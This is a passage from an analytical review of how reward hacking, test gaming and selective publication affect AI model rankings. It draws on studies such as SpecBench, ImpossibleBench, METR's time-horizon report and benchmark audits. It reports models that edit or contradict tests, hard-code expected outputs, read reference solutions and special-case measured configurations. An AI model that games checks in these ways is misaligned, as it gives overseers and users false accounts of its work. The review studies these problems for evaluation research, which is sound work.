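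Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve from data up to *n* = 1,000, and its predictions held when they checked it up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, which moves the peak further out. The formula for reinforcement learning is less exact because it fails close to the starting point.

These curves describe one language model at different stages of optimization. A comparison between models depends on whether they lose the same amount. Gao and colleagues optimized models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger one started higher and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both. An error of equal size in both models cannot reverse their order, so the risk in this set-up comes from optimizing one model much harder than the other. The result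 is only suggestive because it covers just two model sizes.

The gold reward is the output of a model, so the experiment doesn't capture any difference between that model and real people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure. The peak is still hard to predict. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

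### Visible and held-out tests

Programming agents work with a different kind of proxy, a suite of automated tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent sees a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests check the same features in combination. The specification already requires every combination to work, so a correct program should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

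Nearly all the models scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their held-out scores differed widely. The gap between the two scores was larger for weaker models, as measured by MMLU. This puts the visible tests close to the boundary between a weakened and a reversed signal. If every model scores about 98% on the visible tests, and the held-out score stands for quality, a model's bonus is about 98 minus its quality. Each extra point of quality then reduces the bonus by about one point, so the visible scores don't distinguish better models from worse ones, but they don't reverse the ranking either.

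The ranking of two candidate programs reversed within a single run. The task was to build a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. An early candidate was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later candidate had memorized the expected outputs of the visible tests, so it passed 97% of those and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the later program because it selected on the visible score. The genuine compiler led by 43 points in quality, but its bonus (visible score minus held-out score) was only 10 points and the later program's was 97, which met the reversal condition.

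Program size also matters. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. But length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, and some small tasks also produced large gaps relative to their size.

Most of the gap probably isn't due to cheating. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features failed to work together. For this reason, one database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. An honest but limited programmer could produce the same result, so a "reward hacking gap" isn't necessarily evidence of reward hacking. The cause matters little to someone using the score to choose a model, though, because scores on the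 visible tests overstate the program's quality either way.

Better visible tests only sometimes narrowed the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap either.

The effect of the search strategy also depended on the agent. For Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, a strategy that explores several branches gave the best held-out score, while one that always keeps the candidate with the best visible score gave the largest gap. For OpenCode, an open-source agent, the branching strategy gave the largest gap. An evaluator who ranked the strategies using one agent could therefore get the wrong order for the other, and would have seen little sign of the error in the visible scores.

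### Faster programs on the measured cases

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, made a similar comparison with *kernels*, small programs that do heavy calculation on a graphics chip. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each revised kernels for 10 scientific and 12 cryptographic tasks. After each revision, a program measured the kernel's speed on a few configurations, such as particular problem sizes, and kept the revision only if it was faster overall. Nobody told the models to exploit this test. Gallego then measured the final kernel on a configuration not used in the search.

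The search produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. On the held-out configuration, 37 of these were also correct and clearly faster, and the other 16 were not. Gallego attributes nine of the failures to tuning for the measured configurations at the expense of all others, and two to kernels that gave wrong results outside the measured cases. In three more, the model had chosen a general strategy that happened to suit the measured data. The last two were real improvements, but they could not run clearly faster on the held-out configuration because the chip was already working at its limit.

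In 12 of the 16 failures, the new kernel was worse than the one it replaced. Ten were slower and two were incorrect. The score therefore ranked the worse kernel higher in 23% of the apparent wins. Six of the ten slower kernels lost 8% or less, and timing noise may explain some of those. At the other extreme, one kernel was almost three times as fast as its predecessor on the measured cases but less than a quarter as fast on the held-out one.

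Gallego doesn't rank the three models, but the published speeds allow seven pairwise comparisons across five tasks. Five pairs kept their order on the held-out configuration and two reversed, both by very small margins. Opus and GPT-5.5 each had six failures, and Gemini had four. If models fail about equally often, the score can be wrong about many individual kernels without changing the order of the models much.

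The instructions for three cryptographic tasks accidentally described the held-out configuration, and in four cases a model wrote special code for it, which defeated the held-out test. These four kernels count among the 37 successes, so the figure of 16 understates the problem. When Gallego removed the description and repeated the search, none of the models wrote such code, and one kernel's held-out speed fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times.

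Gallego also proves that this kind of selection can inflate a score by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*N*), where *k* is the number of comparisons reported back during the search and *N* is the number of test instances. Four times as much feedback can therefore double the inflation. The proof assumes that a program can detect which instance it is running on and behave differently there. A kernel can do this by reading the size of the problem it receives. An ordinary image classifier has no simple way to treat one test picture differently, which may explain why years of feedback did so little harm to the rankings of image classifiers.

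### When cheating changes an order

Let a model solve a share *h* of the tasks honestly and get credit by cheating on a share *c* of the rest. Its score is

*h* + (1 − *h*)*c*,

and the share of tasks it fails is (1 − *h*)(1 − *c*). If *c* is the same for every model, every failure rate shrinks by the same factor. The gaps get smaller, but the order holds, however common the cheating is. If *c* differs, the order depends on both factors. A model that honestly solves 60% overtakes an honest one at 70% once it cheats on more than a quarter of its remaining tasks.

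Real values of *c* are hard to measure because an outsider can't easily tell a cheating pass from an honest one. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by altering the tests of two programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, so any pass has to be a violation. One set has 349 tasks based on SWE-bench, and the other has 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench. Each set has two versions, one that changes a single expected answer and one that adds a test contradicting another.

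On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50% and OpenAI's earlier o3 in 49%. GPT-4.1 cheated in only about 2%, an estimate based on the 13 cheating runs that Zhong and colleagues classified across two harnesses. The kind of task mattered as much as the model. When a single answer in the tests was changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems.

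The table applies some of these rates to two invented models. A would solve 70% of the tasks honestly and B 60%.

| Source of the cheating rates | A's rate | B's rate | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cheating | 0% | 0% | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 on short problems, for both | 2.9% | 2.9% | 70.9 | 61.2 |
| Opus 4.1 for A, GPT-5 for B | 50% | 54% | 85.0 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4.1 for A, GPT-5 for B | 2% | 54% | 70.6 | 81.6 |
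| GPT-5 for A, o3 for B, strict prompt | 1% | 33% | 70.3 | 73.2 |

The ranking stays the same when cheating is rare, or when it is common but occurs at nearly equal rates. It reverses in the last two rows, where the rates are far apart.

The last row comes from an experiment that varied the prompt on the LiveCodeBench problems. Under two loosely worded prompts, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the contradictory tasks. A strict prompt, which told them to stop and report any flawed test, cut this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. This greatly reduced cheating overall but made it far more unequal between the two models, which is worse for a ranking. The prompts made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original benchmark, so a developer comparing the prompts on ordinary tasks would have seen no reason to prefer one.

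Other precautions can also affect some models much more than others. When Zhong and colleagues let the models hand impossible tasks to a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed much less. Making the test files read-only worked particularly well on Opus 4.1, because Claude models mostly cheated by altering the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods, many of which don't involve changing a file. Closing one loophole can therefore remove the points one model gains by cheating but leave most of another's. Hiding the tests altogether reduced cheating to almost nothing, but it also lowered honest performance.

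These rates can't be applied directly to a published leaderboard. Zhong and colleagues showed the tests to the models, which many benchmarks don't do. A model may also behave differently when a task has an honest solution. They also found more cheating on the impossible versions of tasks whose originals were easy. Models fail mostly on hard tasks, so the *c* that matters for a real score may be lower.

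It is also uncertain which models benefit more from reward hacking. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. This pattern would tend to preserve a ranking, since the stronger models get the larger *c*. In *SpecBench*, the weaker models had the larger gaps, which would tend to disturb the ranking. Both findings may be right, because *ImpossibleBench* measures whether models break an explicit instruction and *SpecBench* measures whether they fail to build a complete program.

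### Three time horizons for one model

Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, faced this choice with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model more than a hundred software tasks that take people from minutes to a day. It uses the results to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

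METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested on the same type of harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It calculated Sol's time horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
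| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The published figures for two Claude models were 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. Under the standard rule, Sol's estimate is just below the figure for Opus 4.6 and further below the one for Mythos Preview. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also described Sol as roughly on a par with Opus 4.6 and less impressive than Mythos. Under either of the other rules, Sol's estimate is far above both published figures, so the same attempts can rank Sol last or first among the three models depending on the rule.

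Even Sol's last place under the standard rule is uncertain, because its interval includes the published figures for both rivals and overlaps the interval for Mythos Preview. METR considers none of Sol's three figures a robust measurement and regards its own tasks as unreliable for measuring horizons as long as the highest estimate.

The estimates are so far apart because few tasks provide information about very long horizons. If a model cheats on those few, the fitted curve depends on how those attempts are scored. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. It may also overstate the model's ability if the model tends to cheat on tasks it couldn't otherwise solve.

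If Sol had made an honest attempt each time it cheated, that attempt would have either failed or succeeded, so the first and third rules give rough limits on what Sol could have done without cheating. The true figure may be well above 11.3 hours. METR doubted that Sol was far ahead of the best existing models, but based this on the long-term trend and on OpenAI-supplied scores from other benchmarks. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

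METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect how much a model cheats, as they did in *ImpossibleBench*. Sol's position therefore depends partly on how it responded to METR's instructions, and different instructions might have produced fewer disputed attempts.

### Recounting the passes

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined how agents had passed tasks on five existing benchmarks. They judged 3,810 successful attempts, each from a record of the agent's actions. A program first scanned the record for suspicious steps. A language model then classified the pass as legitimate or unearned, and a second tried to overturn the verdict. If the two disagreed, another model decided.

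An *unearned pass* is a pass where the agent didn't do the intended task, whatever the reason. Luo and colleagues call it a violation only if there is evidence that the agent deliberately used a specific exploit and that this affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. In the remaining cases, the scorer may have accepted wrong or incomplete work.

The classification seems reasonable but lightly tested. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 attempts and agreed on 34 when separating only legitimate passes from unearned ones. When they also separated violations from other unearned passes, they agreed on 31, and the automated judges matched them on all 31. The same researcher was stricter in every disagreement, so the totals depend partly on how strict the judge is.

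Across all models and benchmarks, about 9% of the passed tasks involved an unearned pass. Most violations came from a few recurring weaknesses, especially reference solutions that the agents could access. The table is calculated from the counts that Luo and colleagues publish for each model, though they don't rerank the models themselves. The last column gives the number of model pairs whose order reverses when the unearned passes are removed, excluding pairs that are tied before or after.

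| Benchmark | Passed tasks with an unearned pass | Leader by all passes | Leader after removal | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic models | 42% | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI models | 36% | GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol (tie) | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 3 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23% | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (tie) | GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 6 |
| SWE Atlas TW | 7% | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 15 |
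| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5% | Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (tie) | Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 (tie) | 4 of 21 |
| MCP Atlas | 3% | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | 0 of 15 |

SWE-Bench Pro has two rows because the two companies' models attempted different numbers of tasks in different harnesses. Among the Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 passed 52 of 70 tasks and its successor, Fable 5.1, passed 36. Without unearned passes, Fable 5 has 13 and Fable 5.1 has 32. Among the OpenAI models, Sol passed 104 tasks and Astra passed 96, but without unearned passes Sol has 31 and Astra has 92. Both rankings reverse by a wide margin because the models' rates of unearned passes differ so much. Three quarters of Fable 5's passes were unearned, compared with a ninth of Fable 5.1's.

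On MCP Atlas, by contrast, which tests how well agents use outside tools, unearned passes were rare for all six models, from 3 to 14 out of 500 tasks attempted. Removing them left the order unchanged, except that Opus 4.8 and Astra became tied. Unearned passes were almost as rare on Terminal-Bench, but Sol had 11 of the 28 and fell from fourth place to sixth, because the models' totals were so close that a few passes could change their order. Totals were even closer on Agents' Last Exam, where the four models had originally passed between 30 and 32 tasks, so their original order meant little.

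Which model leads can also depend on how an unearned pass is defined. GPT-5.1 Codex had 31 unearned passes on SWE-Bench Pro, but only two were violations. If only violations are removed, it stays in first place with 102 passes to Astra's 96. If all unearned passes are removed, Astra leads by 92 to 73. Readers worried about dishonest agents might prefer the first count, while those who want working software have more reason to use the second.

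These recounts don't show how the models would have ranked if they had all worked honestly, because an agent that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it. Fable 5 had committed violations on 24 of the 36 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, while Fable 5.1 committed violations on at most four of the 36. Fable 5.1 therefore found legitimate solutions to at least 20 tasks on which Fable 5 had cheated. If Fable 5 could have solved 20 of its 39 disputed tasks legitimately, it would lead again by 33 to 32. But Fable 5.1 failed 15 of those 39 tasks, so some of Fable 5's shortcuts probably did make up for a missing ability.

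The conditions also differed between models, because Luo and colleagues used records of past tests and didn't equalize access to the internet or to earlier versions of the code. They warn that the low rates for Fable 5.1 and Astra may partly reflect a change in access, so the figures aren't evidence that these models are inherently more honest. Some models had three attempts at each task and others only one. With three attempts, the recount can remove a task that the model also solved legitimately on another attempt, which may affect especially the SWE Atlas TW result. The comparisons of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 and of Sol with Astra on SWE-Bench Pro used one attempt per task.

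The OpenAI row calls for extra caution because GPT-5.1 Codex and Sol both passed all 104 of their tasks, whereas the 77.8% score Paul quoted for SWE-Bench Pro came from a newer test of unnamed models. An older model's perfect score suggests that the sample was unusually favourable to it, and such a sample can't establish a general ranking.

Luo and colleagues also cite an earlier METR audit in which o3 hacked the reward in 30.4% of attempts on one benchmark and 0.7% on another. The model could see the scoring function on the first benchmark, which may have contributed to the difference. A model's cheating rate on one benchmark is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how much its score on another should be corrected.

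### Exploitable benchmarks and their repair

Audits of past attempts can only find exploits that some agent has already used. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for others with BenchJack, an automated system that searches a benchmark for flaws and then tries to exploit them for a high score. It must run the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model under test. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and reached nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. The flaws included answers the agent could access, poor separation between agent and scorer, and scoring rules that gave credit for the wrong thing.

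On these nine benchmarks, the largest possible bonus is close to the whole score, so a model of any quality could in principle come first. The published rankings may still be right, because a reversal needs some models to use the flaws and others not to. If no model uses them, the order is unaffected, and if every model used them fully, all would tie near 100%. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a programming model whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. It had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from existing fixes, and without those answers its score would be about 61%. A rival that scored 70% without copying would then go from 11 points behind to 9 points ahead.

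BenchJack can also repair benchmarks by alternating between attacking and patching them. On four benchmarks without fundamental design faults, this reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to less than 10%. Three rounds were enough to stop every attack it could find on two of them, WebArena (which tests agents on websites) and OSWorld (which tests them on desktop computers), though other attacks might still work.

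Luo and colleagues describe a repair that appeared to work but failed. On one SWE-Bench Pro task, a patch blocked the recorded route to protected material, and repeating the old exploit no longer worked. But a copy of the material remained elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven fresh attempts. After they removed the copy and ran the agents again, none reached the material. They recommend both repeating the old exploit and running fresh attempts, since the first check tests only the known route.

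Repairing a faulty task can separate models that had tied on it. In an engineering task from Agents' Last Exam, three models had each succeeded by retrieving a published description of the robot they were supposed to reconstruct. After Luo and colleagues blocked outside access, each model got three new attempts. Fable 5 succeeded once, legitimately, and the other two failed every time. The original tie gave no information about the models' ability to do such work, and one success in three attempts is too little to show that Fable 5 is better at it.

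A repaired scorer must also still accept honest solutions, or the repair adds a new error that may affect some models more than others. In *Hardening agent benchmarks with adversarial hacker-fixer loops* (2026), one agent looks for exploits, a second changes the scorer to reject them, and a third confirms that legitimate solutions still pass. According to Luo and colleagues' summary, the study audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks and found that an agent could exploit 16% of them given only the task description. On KernelBench, a test of graphics-chip programs, the loop reduced the success rate of attacks from 62% to zero. Such repairs make scores harder to inflate, but only retesting the same models on the repaired tasks can show whether their order changes.

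## What leaderboards and released models' scores show

Developers have published benchmark scores for far more models than researchers have retrained or audited. These scores show how well rankings agree in practice. But companies train their models differently and disclose little about how, so researchers can rarely tell from the scores alone why two rankings differ.

### Agreement between public benchmarks

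Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculated rank correlations between the benchmarks in its database that had at least five models in common with each of the others. A rank correlation compares the models' places rather than their scores. Like tau, it runs from −1 to 1, but it is usually larger than tau for the same two rankings. The median was 0.73 over all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch's methods note gives the last two figures the other way round. This is probably a mistake, because Epoch writes in its summary that agreement across categories is nearly as high as agreement within them.

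If scores follow a bell curve, these medians correspond to a tau of about 0.59 within a category and 0.49 across categories. Two benchmarks in the same category would then rank about 80% of model pairs the same way, compared with 75% for benchmarks in different categories, so sharing a category makes surprisingly little difference. Some individual correlations are very imprecise. Two unrelated benchmarks with only five models in common would reach a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

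Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, as Zhang and colleagues did in their fine-tuning experiments, to look for the pattern behind this agreement. The first component accounts for about half the variation in scores. The benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive weights, so a model that is high on this component tends to do well on all of them. The second component, which is much smaller, gives positive weight to agentic tasks, such as operating a desktop computer, and negative weight to visual tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models highest on it are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

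Such a component can reverse the order of two models that are close in general capability. Suppose an OpenAI model leads a Claude model by 4 points on average, but the component raises Claude's score by 6 points on agent tasks and lowers it by 6 in mathematics. Claude then leads by 2 points on agent tasks and trails by 10 in mathematics.

The evidence for the second component is weak, because it is barely larger than the components random data would produce. Many models also lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using the most similar models. If a Claude model's closest matches were other Claude models, this may have made the family look more distinctive than it is.

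### Why agreement fades among the best models

Newer models trained with more compute tend to do better on almost everything, so even scores on tests of unrelated abilities can correlate strongly. Such a correlation may be little help in comparing models of similar age and compute. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase with age, but it is little help in finding the ten-year-old with the largest vocabulary.

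Suppose two tests measure the same general ability, which has variance *V* across models, and each also measures something of its own with variance *W*. The correlation between the tests is

*V* / (*V* + *W*).

If the models span several years, *V* might be nine times *W*, which gives a correlation of 0.9 between two tests. If the models were released within a few months of each other, *V* might be only a quarter of *W*, and the correlation between the same two tests is then 0.2. Epoch AI warns that its own figures depend on this effect. For example, METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank similarly on almost any test.

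Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond for 34 models from ten laboratories. Most of the scores came from the developers themselves. The correlation was 0.72, and the line that best predicted one score from the other was

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4.

Models typically scored about 8 points above or below this line.

The agreement between the two benchmarks disappears among the 15 entries in the panel that score 76% or more on SWE-bench. The correlation for these entries alone, calculated from Amin's table, is 0.02. The benchmarks rank 52 pairs in the same order and 50 in opposite orders, and the other three pairs are tied on SWE-bench.

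This looks like a breakdown, but the relationship found across all 34 models predicts it. The fifteen entries are within 4.7 points of each other on SWE-bench, which the line converts to 2.4 points on GPQA. That is much less than the typical scatter around the line. If the scatter is the same everywhere, the expected correlation in a restricted group is

*kr* / √(1 − *r*² + *k*²*r*²),

where *r* is the correlation over all the models and *k* is the group's standard deviation on SWE-bench divided by that of all the models. Here *k* is about 0.105, so the expected correlation is only 0.11. With fifteen entries, chance could easily account for the difference between 0.11 and 0.02. One GPQA score in the group, 74.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is so low that it may be an error, and without it the correlation is 0.25.

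Most leads within this group are also too small for SWE-bench to detect reliably, so much of the order could be noise. A low correlation among top models is therefore not evidence that anyone has gamed a benchmark. The benchmark also may not help a buyer choose between the leaders, even if the correlation across all models is high.

*OmniVCBench* (2026), a cell-biology benchmark, shows the same pattern with fewer models. Scores on its multiple-choice and open-ended questions correlated at 0.94 across eleven models, but at only 0.21 among the four proprietary ones. With four models, the margin of error covers almost the whole range from −1 to 1, so the lower figure could be due to chance.

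### Differences between laboratories and their causes

Amin also fitted a separate line for each company. Among Google's models, each extra point on SWE-bench came with 1.15 more points on GPQA, compared with 0.23 among DeepSeek's. Amin interprets this fivefold difference as a sign of how well each company's training improves both abilities together.

The slopes are too unreliable to support that. Google's slope is based on five models, and leaving out the weakest, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lowers it from 1.15 to 0.57, close to the slope for all 34 models. DeepSeek's first model scored 17% on SWE-bench and 66% on GPQA, so the company had much more room to improve on SWE-bench, which would tend to make its slope shallow whatever its training method.

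Amin attributes DeepSeek's shift toward coding to changes in its initial training, and Anthropic's swings between coding and reasoning to later stages of training. The largest Anthropic swing is between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which belong to different product lines, and it depends on the doubtful 74.1%. Amin acknowledges that the distance from the line describes what changed but doesn't explain why.

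One comparison in the table isolates the effect of computation, because both entries are the same model. GPT-5.4 scored 84.2% on GPQA at its standard setting and 92.0% when allowed more computation per answer, which moves it from 13th to third among the fifteen top entries. The table lists the same SWE-bench score for both settings, so it doesn't show whether the extra computation also helped with programming.

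The general component also has more than one possible explanation. Epoch AI suggests that a single underlying ability may improve performance on every task, or that the abilities may be independent but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Scores would look similar in either case. Epoch treats the second component as slight evidence for independent abilities, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

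Unequal preparation explained much of the disagreement between benchmarks in the fine-tuning experiments, and it could also explain why Claude stands out. Public scores can show that a model family does unusually well on some tests, but separating ability from practice requires an experiment. Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks that developers haven't prepared for, though outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

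### Selective publication on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also affect a ranking by choosing which versions of a model to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns these votes into scores. It gives each AI model a strength and assumes that a model of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability

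1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)).

The Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, on which a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of the votes.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4.

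If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, luck alone will make the highest score about 20 points too high on average. To see this effect on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Based on the published intervals, the first difference is about 1.1 standard errors and the second about 2.2, so the second is less likely to be due to luck alone.

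In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena argues that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores are not evidence of a real difference. It also rejects a simulation in which private testing raised the best score by as much as 100 points, because the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. LMArena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in. It also says any developer may test as many versions as the Arena has capacity for. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of its critics work for Cohere, which submits models to it.

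Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides count different gains. The 11 points include only the luck in the winning score. If voters really like some versions more than others, the developer also gains by finding the most popular one, and that gain will persist in new votes. Suppose the true popularity of 27 versions has a standard deviation of 20 points and each score has a standard error of 10. The best score will then be about 45 points above the average, with about 36 points from real popularity and 9 from luck.

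LMArena considers it good that the Arena helps developers find their best model. Those 36 points are a legitimate gain if the version is popular because it answers better. If it is only friendlier or more long-winded, the points overstate its ability, and a rival that submitted only one version had no chance at a similar gain.

If a developer had tested more than ten versions of a model in parallel, LMArena planned to label the model's score provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes. This would remove most of the inflation due to luck, but none of the advantage from selecting the version voters liked best. Singh and colleagues instead want the Arena to publish the score of every version submitted and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

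Companies can also train on the prompts that Arena visitors write. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 41 fully open-source models together received 9%. They also fine-tuned a model with different shares of Arena data in its training mix. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as judge. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data can help on a similar test, but not how much it improved any company's Arena rank.

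### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the Arena. The version Meta released for download ranked 32nd, according to a social-media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. That put it below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Meta's announcement, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), attributed the Arena score to "an experimental chat version". LMArena later said, in a statement Willison also reproduces, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to suit human preferences. A careful reader of the announcement could have known that the score belonged to a different version, but not how much the difference mattered.

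Longer answers and heavier formatting can attract votes, so the Arena offers a *style control* setting that adjusts for them. According to The Decoder, this setting lowered the experimental version from second place to fifth. Length and formatting seem to explain only part of its advantage over the released version, though the adjustment may miss other things voters like, such as a friendly tone. The drop in rank is also a poor measure of the advantage, because the score gaps between neighboring models can vary across the list.

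The Arena may have ranked both versions correctly by voters' preferences, but it would be a mistake to choose the downloadable version based on the experimental version's rank. The two ranks don't show whether the customisation made the experimental version worse at anything else, so the case is not clear evidence of a reversed signal.

### How few votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they could remove to change the leader. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and then recalculated all the scores exactly. The table gives the fewest removals they found that swapped first and second place.

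| Ranking | Judge | Results removed | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

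Two versions of GPT-4 held the top two places on Chatbot Arena. The two decisive votes were losses by one of them to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In the Bradley–Terry model, a vote's pull on a model's estimated strength is proportional to the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of winning. A loss by a model with a 95% predicted chance of winning therefore pulls almost twice as hard as a loss to an equally strong model.

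This is a worst case, because Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. But the result does show that the two models were practically tied. If a model wins about half of 5,000 votes, its number of wins typically varies by about 35 by chance, so a lead that depends on two votes is far smaller than the sampling error. Basketball ratings were also fragile, which suggests that the fragility comes more from close competition at the top than from anything peculiar to AI voting.

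MT-bench was much more robust, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be due to its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. But it also includes only six models, and its leader may have been further ahead.

### Rankings checked against real outcomes

Votes and agreement between benchmarks are indirect evidence of how models will do in practice. A stricter check is to compare a benchmark's ranking with results outside it, as *RehearsalBench* does. Twelve models forecast the effects of changes at simulated bank call centres. They then forecast the effects of 33 real organisational changes, using only information from before each change. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.92. The same five models led both rankings and the same three came last, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from second to fifth.

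The estimated correlation is 0.92, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.92. The estimate is also the upper end of the interval because a different sample of real changes could easily lower such a high correlation but hardly raise it. The interval doesn't account for error in the benchmark ranking, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Models might have had prior information about how some of the real changes turned out. The researchers disguised the organisations, but at least one model identified the source of 37 of the 38 changes they first considered. They therefore left out 29 combinations of model and change in which the model seemed to have information about the outcome. When they also removed every change whose source a model had identified, the correlation was still 0.83.

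The 33 real changes came from varied settings, and 16 of them involved software teams that had adopted AI coding tools. But the result depends most on two changes at a single US bank, and without them the correlation falls to 0.73. The researchers had also used that bank's records to check their simulator, so these two are the least independent part of the test.

The ranking may carry over partly because some models estimate their own uncertainty better than others. For each effect, a model gave a range meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time. Its penalty was the width of the range plus ten times how far the outcome fell outside it, so overconfident models did badly in both settings. The share of outcomes that fell inside a model's ranges for simulated changes had a correlation of 0.78 with the share for real changes. A manager who needs only a single best estimate may therefore find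 the benchmark ranking less useful than the 0.92 figure suggests.

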